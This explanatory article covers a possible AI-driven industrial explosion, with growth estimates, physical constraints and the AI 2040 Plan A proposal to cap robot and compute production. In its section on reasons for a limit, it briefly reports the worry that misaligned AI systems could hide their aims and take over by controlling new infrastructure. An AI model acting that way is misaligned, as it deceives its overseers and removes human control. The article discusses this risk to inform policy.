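# Limiting an AI-driven industrial explosion with controlled economic zones and caps on robot and compute production

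## What is an industrial explosion, and why limit one?

An industrial explosion is a rapid acceleration of physical production that could begin once robots directed by artificial intelligence (AI) can build more robots, factories and computer chips. It has not happened yet, and the idea is a conjecture about what would follow if AI systems learned to do nearly all the manual and mental work that people now do. By several estimates, the output of such an economy would double in about a year, compared with decades today. Some researchers want governments to limit that growth. The fullest proposal is Plan A, a deal between the United States and China that the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out in July 2026. It would confine AI-run industry to monitored zones and cap the growth of robots and of compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems.

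### The feedback loop

Factories have automated one manual task after another since the Industrial Revolution without setting off such a process. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) explain that machines and people depend on each other, so a firm that keeps adding machines soon runs short of workers to use them. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that twice as many workers with twice as many tools can make about twice as much, a property economists call constant returns to scale. Today's economy can reinvest its output in tools but not in workers, so doubling the tools less than doubles output. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, the physicist Binder (2026) adds that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the remainder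 replaces worn-out equipment.

Once robots can do manual workers' jobs, factories can manufacture their workforce. Suppose there are R robots, and each one, together with its share of the factories, adds r new robots in a year. The number of robots then grows at the rate dR/dt = rR and doubles every (ln 2)/r years. If technology doesn't improve, r stays constant and each doubling takes the same amount of time. That exponential growth is already fast, but the word "explosion" implies that growth also accelerates. As manufacturers gain experience and AI systems improve the designs, robots become cheaper to build, r rises, and each doubling takes less time than the last. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore define an industrial explosion as "a rapid and sustained increase in the rate of society's industrial expansion".

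In *The Industrial Explosion*, a note for the research institute Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) picture machines spread over many factories that make parts for one another and reproduce only as a group. An industrial explosion therefore does not require any single robot to copy itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoid, because most equipment is built for human bodies, but later ones would not need to be.

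The growth in question is in physical things, such as steel, houses, power stations and drones. Gross domestic product (GDP) is a poor measure of it, because mass production by robots would make manufactured goods very cheap and so shrink their share of GDP. This happened to a milder degree in American agriculture, where productivity rose enormously and the sector fell to less than one per cent of GDP.

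### How it differs from an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a similar loop in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, and the improved systems do that research better. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to start first, because mental work is easier to automate than physical work. AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than physical labour. It leaves plentiful records to learn from, in documents and meeting notes, while data about physical tasks are expensive to gather. It also takes place entirely on computers, so it avoids the frictions of the physical world.

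They expect it to run faster as well. By their figures, AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years and AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years to double. The larger difference is that a developer that has trained a capable AI system can run millions of copies of it at once, whereas a manufacturer with a perfect humanoid robot would need years to produce millions. In the default course of events described in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, software improves so quickly that only two months separate AI that outdoes top human experts from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at practically every mental task.

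Not everyone expects such a clear sequence. 80,000 Hours describes two camps. One foresees an intelligence explosion of three to twelve months, driven by better algorithms and followed by the industrial explosion. The other, which includes more economists, expects algorithms to play a small part and chips and robots to drive a gradual acceleration over five to twenty years. Binder concludes that industrial growth would be explosive even without an intelligence explosion. He assumes that AI can do human work at a competitive cost but does not improve itself to superintelligence.

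Whichever came first, an intelligence explosion and an industrial explosion would feed each other. AI runs on chips and electricity, and robots could build the chip plants and power stations. The extra compute would let developers run more copies of an AI system and train better ones, which would in turn direct the robots and improve the factories. 80,000 Hours argues that without robots, an intelligence explosion would slow to a stop once AI ran out of work it could do without a body and another chip no longer earned back its cost. A limit on either robots or chips would therefore help limit both AI and industry.

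### Three stages

In a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages, which they offer as a scheme rather than a forecast.

An industrial explosion would begin with **AI-directed human labour**. Workers might wear phones through which an AI system would watch and listen to their work and advise them moment by moment. AI could also use this data to work out how to reorganise a whole factory, and could coordinate large numbers of people on one complicated project. This stage needs only better software, so it could come early. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it would raise output roughly tenfold: about twofold from more productive workers, threefold from better-run firms, and twofold from office workers who move into manual jobs after AI takes over their old ones. But this is a one-time gain, which ends when people are working about as efficiently as they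 can.

**Autonomous robot factories** would follow as robots took over the physical tasks one by one. The loop closes only at this stage, because the workforce itself can now multiply. The earliest autonomous robots might specialise in making other robots, because no other task would pay so well. Binder's account of the transition suggests that it would not feel like abundance at first, because investors bidding against each other for machine tools and construction workers would push up the prices of physical goods. More people might also go into factory work while the boom lasted.

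The final stage is **nanotechnology**, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. The argument for it is based on how much faster small things reproduce than large ones. Bacteria can double in hours, and fruit flies, which have brains and limbs, can double in days. If engineers could make machines that reproduced as living things do, physical labour might double in days or weeks. This is the most speculative stage, because the argument relies on biology and general engineering principles, and no working example of such a machine exists.

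### Growth rates, chips and permits

Writers on the subject use both annual growth and doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double. A quantity that multiplies by g each year doubles every 12 × (ln 2)/(ln g) months.

| Growth factor per year | Increase per year | Doubling time | Size after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8x | 80% | about 14 months | about 19 times the start |
| 2x | 100% | 12 months | 32 times |
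| 4x | 300% | 6 months | 1,024 times |
| 8x | 700% | 4 months | 32,768 times |

For comparison, Davidson and Hadshar report that the number of robots in the world last doubled over six years, or about 12% growth a year. The Plan A scenario caps robot and compute production at fourfold growth a year, but a summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview about the plan on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, describes one doubling a year. After five years, fourfold annual growth gives a result 32 times larger than annual doubling. The same summary gives GDP growth of about 85% in the scenario's early 2030s, close to the top row of the table.

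Chips need their own unit because a cap on the number of chips would encourage manufacturers to build fewer, more powerful ones. AI 2027, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, measures compute in floating point operations, the additions and multiplications that a program performs. H100-equivalents convert this into a count of hardware, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would match the performance of a given stock of chips. For example, 1,000 chips that are each twice as fast as an H100 count as 2,000 H100-equivalents.

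A cap is a legal limit on the number of robots or chips, or on how fast that number may grow. A permit is the right to produce or operate one unit under the cap. If holders may buy and sell permits, the system is a form of cap-and-trade.

### Reasons for a limit

The possible gains are not in dispute. Davidson and Hadshar write that cheap physical labour could relieve hunger and disease and give everyone the comfort only the very rich have now. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor in July 2026 that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers". The case for a limit rests on five dangers, three of which Kokotajlo gives as reasons for Plan A as a whole: loss of control over AI, the concentration of power, and a faster race if an agreement fails.

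Loss of control concerns AI systems that pursue aims their makers never intended. Such a system depends on people as long as they run the power stations, repair the machines and make the chips, but self-reproducing industry would end that dependence. Davidson and Hadshar note that many of the ways AI could overthrow humanity involve controlling new physical infrastructure, so a faster industrial explosion would make a takeover possible sooner. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez he thinks that, under current conditions, AI systems would more likely than not turn on people. He says this is hard to prevent partly because a capable system with the wrong aims might hide them until it no longer had to, so some failures may not be discovered until it is too late.

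The worry that a country could suddenly gain a military lead comes mainly from writers outside the AI Futures Project. Weapons are made in factories, and an automated economy would need no defence workers to make them and fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that authoritarian states might grow faster than democracies, because they can hold down consumption to reinvest more, or because they care less about environmental rules. Relatedly, Kokotajlo wants AI development to be slow and open enough for other countries to catch up with the leaders.

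Automation could also concentrate power within a country. Governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and Binder thinks this need has supported political accountability. He compares a fully automated state to one funded by oil, whose rulers can ignore the population. Kokotajlo warns that a few chief executives, or one president, could command vast numbers of AI systems more capable than any human staff. In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that the plan is meant to prevent either the end of the world or a permanent "techno-oligarchy".

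People might also lose their jobs faster than institutions could respond. Laws, schools and welfare systems change only as fast as people can deliberate, and often on fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the American drug regulator, which must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead and did so even for the first COVID-19 vaccines. They calculate that if history had run ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Plan A would soften such a shock but not prevent it. In its scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and a citizens' dividend, a regular payment to everyone, replaces the lost wages.

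The remaining danger arises only if governments have first agreed to slow AI down. Compute would keep accumulating during the agreement, and Kokotajlo warns that if the agreement then collapsed, the parties would resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. Plan A therefore calls for destroying new data centres if the deal collapses. A large robot workforce could undo that precaution by rebuilding chip plants quickly, and the cap on robots is partly meant to prevent this.

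### Who has proposed limits

Analysis of the industrial explosion came before proposals to restrain it. The two Forethought researchers' note, published in May 2025, covered only how the process might unfold. Also in 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse called for preparations such as spreading data centres across democratic countries and designing new institutions early, but those they list at the outset include no ceiling on production. In January 2026, *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) applied tradable permits to AI, but its purpose was to reward efficiency, so that academics and small companies could afford to take part and energy use would fall.

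In July 2026, Plan A combined the two lines of thought, with caps on both robots and compute. Readers soon proposed stricter alternatives in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement. One would heavily restrict the supply of compute but let research on algorithms continue. Another would have China and US allies destroy their advanced chip plants and the machines that equip them. Binder's essay, published that August, proposed no cap. He expects regulation to slow the spread of robots but doubts that governments could stop it altogether, because any country that let robots in would be vastly richer within a few years.

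## How fast could automated industry grow without limits?

A cap on industrial growth matters only if growth would otherwise exceed it. Plan A's limit of fourfold growth a year would let the number of robots double every six months, far faster than it grows today. Whether full automation would push growth past that limit depends on how quickly machines could reproduce themselves, and estimates of their doubling time range from a few days to a few years.

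### Robots and chips today

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) in its *Press Releases* (2026). They installed more than 600,000 that year, but the stock rose by only about 400,000, so roughly a third of the new robots replaced retired ones. At 9% a year, the stock would double in about eight years. Yearly installations had barely changed before 2025. The 2024 total of 542,000 was 2% below the record of two years earlier, according to IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025). China accounts for 54% of installations and has around 2 million of the robots in operation, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

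General-purpose humanoids are still rare. MacAskill and Moorhouse guessed in 2025 that manufacturers were making about 10,000 a year.

AI hardware has grown much faster. The compute used in notable training runs has risen about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, according to the same source, and no count of robots has grown nearly as fast. Most of the growth in compute came from using more chips, since chips themselves improve far more slowly. The figure doesn't measure growth in the world's stock of AI chips, though, because a developer can also enlarge a training run by using a bigger share of the chips it already owns or by running it for longer.

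### From better-directed workers to robots

Davidson and Hadshar have only thin evidence for the tenfold gain they expect from AI-directed human labour. They base the twofold gain from better workers partly on American labourers' pay, which ranges from $13 to $26 an hour, and partly on studies in which a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. They base the threefold gain from better management on the gap between top firms and average ones. The last doubling, from office workers who take up manual jobs, is a guess. Multiplying the three gives 12, which they round down to ten. Multiplying is right only if the gains are independent, but top firms may do well partly because they hire the best workers, in which case the estimate counts some of the gain twice. The estimate also leaves out the extra machines and materials that ten times the output would need.

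If the gain did occur, output growth could exceed a limit of fourfold a year without any more robots. This would happen if output rose tenfold in less than about 20 months, and a cap on robots would not slow it.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate an initial doubling time of about a year for the robots that follow. They base this partly on American manufacturers, which in 2022 added value equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment. If all of that added value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. They expect round-the-clock operation and better management by AI to cut this to a year or less, even after allowing for slow construction and the cost of robot labour.

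MacAskill and Moorhouse also calculate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. In their example, a $100,000 robot replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year but can work about five times the hours, so its labour is worth $250,000 a year. After $25,000 for electricity, compute and maintenance, the owner earns a return of about 200% a year and recovers the price in under six months. An owner who spent all the earnings on more robots could double the fleet in that time, which is about fourfold growth a year.

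However, the price of one robot understates the cost of expanding a whole industry. It includes only a small charge for the factory, because the factory will go on making robots for years. If robot numbers doubled every year, manufacturers would have to build new factories at the same pace. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could multiply the factory cost per robot by ten, and hurried construction would add more. These corrections raise their own estimate of the payback time from five months to between one and two years. They then subtract the cost of human office work, which AI would do, and end up at about a year again. They put less weight on this method than on the comparison with factory values.

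Another weakness of the payback calculation is that it values the robot's work at today's wages, which would fall as robots multiplied, lowering the return. MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a much slower example, based on factories instead of robots. If automated factories could copy themselves in two years and devoted three-quarters of their capacity to doing so, their number would double about every two and a half years.

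### How much growth could accelerate

These figures describe the start of the process, with roughly today's technology. In many industries, costs fall by a steady proportion each time total production doubles. Davidson and Hadshar collect estimates of this effect for chemicals, energy, electronics and other sectors. They conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before robots cost half as much to make. The growth rate would then be twice as high. For the economy as a whole, the estimate is three doublings.

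Suppose the number of robots takes a year to double at first, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. After three years, there are eight times as many robots as at the start, and their number is growing fourfold a year. Growth would reach that rate after one year if costs halved with every doubling, and after five years if they halved with every five doublings.

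The same arithmetic shows that the process can't continue indefinitely. Each group of three doublings takes half as long as the one before, so the number of robots would become infinite after six years. Some physical limit must slow growth before then. Davidson and Hadshar base their upper bound, a doubling in days or weeks, on the same comparison with living things as their nanotechnology stage. They offer rats, whose numbers can double in about six weeks, as a more cautious comparison than fruit flies. By extrapolating the cost curves, they also find that robots would reach doubling times of less than a day before they filled the Earth. That calculation extends the curves very far, and they say they have no trustworthy data on how robot costs fall.

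### The input-output model

The most detailed estimate is based on input-output tables, which governments use to track production. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, sets out the method, and Binder's August essay presents the results for general readers. The tables record what every industry buys from every other, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

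Binder uses the American tables for 2017, which divide the economy into about 400 industries. He adds official data on the buildings and equipment each industry owns, how fast they wear out, and how many hours factories run. He then assumes that robots and AI replace all workers while every other production method stays the same, and calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

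Let x be the list of each industry's yearly output. A table A gives the goods that each industry uses up per dollar of output, including replacements for worn-out equipment. A table B gives the buildings and equipment that each industry needs per dollar of yearly output. If every industry grows at the same rate g, the goods left over from production must exactly supply the new capital:

(I − A)x = gBx

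Here I is the identity matrix, so the left side is total output minus what production uses up. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest possible g, which is one divided by the largest eigenvalue of (I − A)⁻¹B. The matching x is the mix of industries that can sustain that rate.

Suppose an economy's only product is machines. It makes $100 billion of them a year and uses up $40 billion in the process, leaving a net output of $60 billion. To do this it needs a stock of $84 billion of machines, or 1.4 years of net output. If it reinvests all its net output, its growth rate g is 60/84, or about 0.71 a year, and it doubles in (ln 2)/0.71 years, just under one year.

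For the real economy, the answer depends mainly on how many hours the machines run. The table below converts Binder's rates into growth per year. Each row adds one cost to those in the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Factories run as today | Staffed round the clock, with normal stoppages | 168 hours a week, no stoppages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, everything reinvested | 1.8x | 2.3x | 4.0x |
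| Robots and compute cost money | 1.8x | 2.2x | 3.5x |
| Mining and energy become costlier | 1.7x | 2.0x | 3.3x |
| Construction and installation take time | 1.6x | 1.8x | 2.6x |
| People consume part of the output | 1.3x | 1.4x | 1.8x |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the two right-hand columns. With construction delays but no consumption, it would double every 9 to 14 months. Growth comes close to fourfold only if labour is free and factories never stop, even for maintenance. He calls those running hours a theoretical maximum.

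His treatment of wear and tear slightly favours the faster columns. He assumes that a machine loses value at the same yearly rate however hard it works, so running it for longer yields more output with no extra depreciation. If wear rose in line with output, the growth rate would be about 2.5 percentage points lower with round-the-clock staffing and 9 points lower with no stoppages. On the other hand, official depreciation figures include equipment that owners discard when something better comes along, which would not happen in an economy with fixed technology. Neither correction changes the results much.

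Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working nearly all the time and replacing labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. The economy takes far longer to double because it must also reproduce its steel mills, power stations and machine tools. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%, while construction rises from 4.7% to 19.5% and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%.

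According to the tables in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lowers the growth rate by about two-fifths. With factories running as they do today, the doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 2.1. In the essay, however, Binder writes that even a tenfold increase would not affect the growth rate significantly.

### Getting there from today's economy

All these rates assume an economy already devoted to machinery, metals and construction. The American economy would take years to shift to that mix. Binder modelled the transition by grouping industries into 71 sectors and having a hypothetical planner divide each sector's output between consumption and new capacity. In the model, machine tools are scarce at the start. Electricity takes about four years to double and two more to double again, because the sector is already large and needs a lot of capital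 to expand.

A simpler calculation shows what the length of the transition depends on. Suppose that investors put a fraction s of the existing economy's output into an automated sector each year, and that this sector reinvests everything it makes at the growth rate g. If it needs capital worth c years of its output, it catches up with the old economy after

(1/g) × ln(1 + gc/s) years.

For illustration, if g is 0.6 and c is 3, the transition takes about four and a half years with 13% of output invested and twelve and a half years with 0.1%. Cutting investment 130-fold delays the transition by only eight years because the new sector soon funds its own growth.

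Robot numbers would rise much faster than the economy. In Binder's model, robot production goes from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years. Under a cap of fourfold growth a year, a stock of 10,000 humanoids would take at least five years to reach 10 million. The cap could therefore start limiting robot numbers early, while the economy as a whole was still taking years to double. It would be much looser if it also counted the 5 million industrial robots already in factories, because fourfold growth would then allow 20 million robots after one year.

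### A population of androids

Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, treat humanoid robots as a demographer would a population. They start with about 10,000 in 2025 and use Morgan Stanley Research's projection of a billion in 2050. That would require average growth of 58% a year, or a doubling every year and a half. If the same pattern continued, there would be about 4 billion androids by 2100, compared with 10.2 billion people.

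That projection assumes that people go on organising the factories. The authors then add a hypothetical process in which androids help to build more androids. Let r be the number of new androids that each existing one contributes in a year, and δ the fraction that retire each year. Let a be the size of the android population, and let K describe whether androids become more or less productive as that population grows. The process sustains its own growth when

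(r/δ) × e^(Ka) > 1.

If K is zero, this means each android must help build more than one successor during its working life. An android that lasts ten years would have to contribute more than a tenth of a new one each year.

The model has four regimes for android production. Today's androids are *externally manufactured*, because human-run industry makes all of them. In an *android-assisted* economy, androids contribute noticeably to production but less than human-run industry does. If androids came to dominate production, their population might become *self-sustaining but saturated*, levelling off because each android became less productive as the population grew. Otherwise the population would be *self-amplifying* and keep growing until it met a constraint not included in the model.

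Nobody has measured r or K, so the model cannot predict which regime would follow. Its slow baseline comes from a market projection, with the timing borrowed from a scenario for the United States alone. Zaccone and colleagues also run a "deliberately extreme" test in which androids match the human population by 2050. If K is zero, even this requires androids to add only about 27% a year to their number through their own work from 2035, less than half of Binder's growth rate for round-the-clock factories with delays included. The two results are compatible because Binder calculates how fast machines could reproduce if everyone prioritized it, while Zaccone and colleagues start from what investors expect to sell.

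### What could slow it down

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about his series. A reader who reposted the interview commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Most arguments for slower growth concern why actual growth would fall short of what production methods allow.

Chip plants may be the hardest thing to multiply, because they depend on very specialised equipment that takes a long time to make, and extra money may not speed that up. Binder's model suggests that this would matter little, because data centres need such a small share of output. But the tables group advanced chips with simpler ones, so they would not show a shortage of the most advanced equipment. The model also relies on a rough estimate of the compute needed to match a human brain. Plausible estimates span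 four orders of magnitude, and Binder's test of tenfold higher costs does not reach the upper end. He replies that the compute needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling, so a shortage would probably be temporary. That seems reasonable, though it relies on technical progress that his model otherwise excludes.

**Energy** is a more serious constraint on the headline figures. Binder finds that building the capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Assuming round-the-clock staffing and no construction delays, his growth rate falls from 0.79 a year with fossil fuels to 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and batteries, which raises the doubling time from 11 months to about 17 or 18. The growth table above uses a cruder adjustment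 for costlier energy that lowers the rate only to 0.70, so it probably overstates growth in an economy that gives up fossil fuels. Even the solar figure is optimistic, because it includes only four hours of battery storage, which would not keep factories running overnight. In the long run there is no shortage of sunlight. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar panels on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could raise the world's energy use a hundredfold.

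**Minerals** would become harder to extract as miners turned to poorer deposits. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that the world lacks enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times as much GDP. Even if this is right, GDP could still double almost five times. Binder estimates that mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much capital over the first several doublings, but that metals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, because mining is such a small part of the economy. His estimates for each metal come from an appendix he describes as less polished and written with heavy AI assistance. Copper looks like the tightest constraint. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that using solar panels to raise the world's total energy use a hundredfold would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three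 times the amount in all known and suspected deposits. They answer that better technology could extract copper from poorer rock or replace it with other materials.

**Construction times** matter more the faster the economy grows, since a factory that takes two years to build misses two years of compounding. Most factories take one to two years, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder assumes an average wait of six months for structures and one month for equipment. If structures instead take two years and equipment six months, growth is considerably slower, at 0.46 a year, but the economy still doubles every 18 months. Permits could add to these delays, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that any country that waived its permits would soon have most of the world's industry.

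**Demand** is a less physical worry, because someone has to want all this output. Binder replies that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's production. That is only three or four doublings, and beyond that point his argument relies on rivalry between companies and between states. In one of his examples, two countries start equal, one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, and after two years the first produces twice as much as the second. This gives governments a strong reason to keep expanding, but they could also agree to stop. If people everywhere consumed half of what the machines made, the economy would still double every 20 months.

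**Slow adoption** is the objection with the most historical support. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay notes how hard it is for a rich country to sustain growth of even 3% a year. Binder answers that rich countries need new ideas to grow because they cannot manufacture workers, and an automated economy could. He grants that companies would take time to adopt the technology but expects a delay of only a few years. He also considers the possibility that machines never master some tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, since everyone displaced from the other 19 could do the remaining one. This assumes that the displaced workers can learn the job and that having more of them gets more of it done. A safety inspection or a planning decision may take just as long however many people are available.

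### Which estimates exceed fourfold growth

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | Above fourfold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated factories that copy themselves | 2.5 years | 1.3x | No |
| Projection of a billion humanoids by 2050 | 1.5 years | 1.6x | No |
| Input-output model, with delays and full reinvestment | 9 to 14 months | 1.8x to 2.6x | No |
| Robots at the start of full automation | about 1 year | about 2x | No |
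| Input-output model, free labour and no stoppages | 6 months | 4.0x | Just below |
| Robot payback, all earnings reinvested | just under 6 months | just over 4x | Slightly |
| Robots after their cost has halved | 6 months, then less | 4x, then more | Yes, after about 1 to 5 years |
| Upper bound from biology | days or weeks | hundreds of times or more | Yes |

With today's production methods, a fourfold limit would rarely restrain industry as a whole. It could restrain growth in the number of humanoids in the early years, when there are very few, and it would restrain everything else once technical progress had made robots much cheaper. The case for setting the limit at fourfold therefore rests largely on how fast robot costs would fall, the part of the forecast with the least data. A limit of one doubling a year, the version in Rodriguez and Cox's summary, would restrain growth sooner,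 because that rate is within the range Binder's model gives even without technical progress.

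## What does AI 2040: Plan A propose?

The fourfold limit comes from a 90-page scenario that the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, published on 9 July 2026. The scenario covers 2027 to 2040 year by year, and more than a dozen supplements give further detail. The limits on industry are one part of a much larger agreement about AI.

### Who wrote it, and what kind of document it is

The scenario's six authors are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for business readers, notes that Larsen started the project and had the final say on its content. Press coverage tends to lead with Kokotajlo, who once worked at OpenAI and who supplied many of the scenario's main ideas and wrote much of the text. Dean led the modelling of compute and the economy.

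*AI 2040: Plan A* calls itself a recommendation rather than a prediction, though it does predict the effects of the policies it recommends. The fourfold limit is a proposal, while the economic growth that follows it in the scenario is a forecast. The scenario assumes that American leaders make good decisions. According to Astral Codex Ten, the authors tried to make all other governments behave realistically, including by cheating when it is to their advantage. A columnist in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* still found that the scenario read a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside self-interest.

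The team wrote *AI 2040: Plan A* as a story because they think most AI policy proposals prove unworkable once someone tries to describe, in plausible detail, a world in which they succeed. The day after the story was published, Larsen (2026) wrote in *Plan A* that nobody had publicly worked through a rival plan in nearly as much depth, and that the team still had "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy.

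Five of the authors estimated how likely governments are to adopt something like Plan A, and their answers ranged from 3% to 15%. All five thought it more likely that AI companies would race ahead at nearly full speed, which they gave a 25% to 50% chance. Lifland also estimated that if governments attempted Plan A from early 2029, it would have a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by AI systems with the wrong aims and a 42% chance of leading to a great future, though he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. Hamamoto first reported the 42% as the plan's overall chance of success, leaving out the condition that governments attempt it, and later corrected this. All these estimates are for the plan as a whole, so they give little indication of how much the authors think the limits on robots contribute.

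The text has also changed since July. Its changelog lists corrections as late as 23 September 2026, and published summaries differ on some prominent numbers. For example, Astral Codex Ten reported at launch that the citizens' dividend would start at $25,000 a year in 2033, but in the edition Hamamoto read on 4 October, it starts at $45,000 in 2032.

### The deal between the United States and China

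In the scenario, an American president proposes a joint slowdown in 2029 and China accepts. The owners of large data centres and chip factories declare what they have bought and sold, starting with every company that has bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million. Each country sends inspectors to the other's sites, and developers stop training new AI systems but keep running existing ones. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute, and most of the world has joined what becomes the Consortium. Training resumes in 2030 in audited data centres, and developers share almost all their research, which lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The members arrange for each side's compute to be destroyed if the deal collapses. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, the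 Consortium stops making it more capable and spends several years learning how to make it trustworthy. A cautious advance towards superintelligence begins in 2040.

### The limits on industry

In the scenario, the Consortium extends the deal to industry because inspecting data centres would not prevent an arms race in factories. In Astral Codex Ten's example, if the American and Chinese economies started out equal and grew by 150% and 100% a year respectively, the American one would be nine times as large after ten years. The Consortium is also responding to the worry that someone could turn the technology behind a cancer cure into a biological weapon.

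Plan A would first restrict AI-enabled industry to special economic zones, which inspectors would monitor much as they do data centres. Governments normally create such zones to attract business with lower taxes or lighter rules, but Plan A would use them to limit where companies can run this kind of industry. The zones would also keep the largest factories away from people's homes.

The members then agree to limit growth in their total production of robots and compute to fourfold a year. AI 2040: Plan A puts the word "only" in quotation marks when it states this limit.

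Each country also has its own ceiling, which for the United States in 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. The Consortium gives 35% of robots and compute to the United States, 20% to China and 45% to all other countries. If those shares already apply in 2032, the worldwide ceilings would be about 230 million robots and 14 billion H100-equivalents.

Companies need a permit for each robot, and they want so many more robots than the ceiling allows that a permit costs about $200,000, twice the price of a robot in MacAskill and Moorhouse's payback example. The government spends most of the permit revenue on the citizens' dividend.

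A ceiling of 80 million would allow about one robot for every four Americans, and is 16 times the number of industrial robots in the world's factories in 2025. The growth needed to reach the ceilings depends on what counts as a robot. If industrial robots count, the world's stock would have to grow from 5 million in 2025 to 230 million in 2032, or by about 73% a year, compared with 9% now. If only humanoids count, the stock would have to more than quadruple every year, starting from about 10,000, and manufacturers would have to exceed the plan's growth limit for years to reach its ceiling.

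The scenario might also introduce the limits too late to soften the loss of jobs. Its timeline assumes that AI could fully automate AI research in 2030 if governments did nothing. Kokotajlo expects faster progress. He told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that the chance of such automation by the end of 2028 was about 50%. If robots also arrived early, many people could lose their jobs before a cap set for 2032 had any effect. The scenario's one-page summary for policymakers, written in September, recommends tracking compute, enforcing export controls and researching ways to verify a deal. According to Hamamoto, none of its near-term recommendations concerns robots.

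### Does the cap apply to production or to the total?

The growth limit applies to the number of robots or chips made in a year. The American ceiling of 80 million robots seems to limit how many the country may have, though the wording could also mean how many it may make in 2032.

While growth continues at the maximum rate, the difference is modest. Suppose that manufacturers make P robots this year, that production has quadrupled every year until now, and that no robots have worn out. The total number in existence is then

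P × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = (4/3)P.

The total number of robots is always a third larger than the latest year's production, so it also grows fourfold a year. If manufacturers made 80 million robots in 2032, the country has about 107 million by the end of that year, but if 80 million is the total, they made 60 million in 2032.

The difference between capping yearly production and capping the total number of robots would matter much more if the Consortium later wanted to stop growth. If it froze yearly production at 60 million, the country could still add up to 60 million robots every year, whereas freezing the total would allow manufacturers only to replace robots that wore out.

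### Fourfold growth or one doubling a year?

Rodriguez and Cox's summary appears to give a stricter limit of one doubling a year, but this is probably a forecast for the whole economy under the plan, while the cap allows robot and compute production to grow fourfold. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the same interview, 80,000 Hours writes that the slowdown would still involve "economic growth roughly doubling every year". This makes more sense if it means that the economy doubles in size, although the literal meaning is that the growth rate doubles. Rodriguez and Cox give GDP growth of 85% for the early 2030s, which would double the economy in about thirteen and a half months.

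It is unclear from the scenario's figures whether compute grows as fast as the cap allows. World compute reaches 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034, about four times the 14 billion implied by the American ceiling for 2032. If the 2032 figure is for the end of that year and the 2034 figure is for the start, compute grows about as fast as the cap allows. If the figures are two full years apart, it only doubles each year.

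The two rates lead to very different numbers of robots. The table starts from the American ceiling of 80 million in 2032.

| Year | Fourfold growth a year | One doubling a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 80 million | 80 million |
| 2034 | 1.3 billion | 320 million |
| 2036 | 20 billion | 1.3 billion |
| 2038 | 330 billion | 5.1 billion |
| 2040 | 5.2 trillion | 20 billion |

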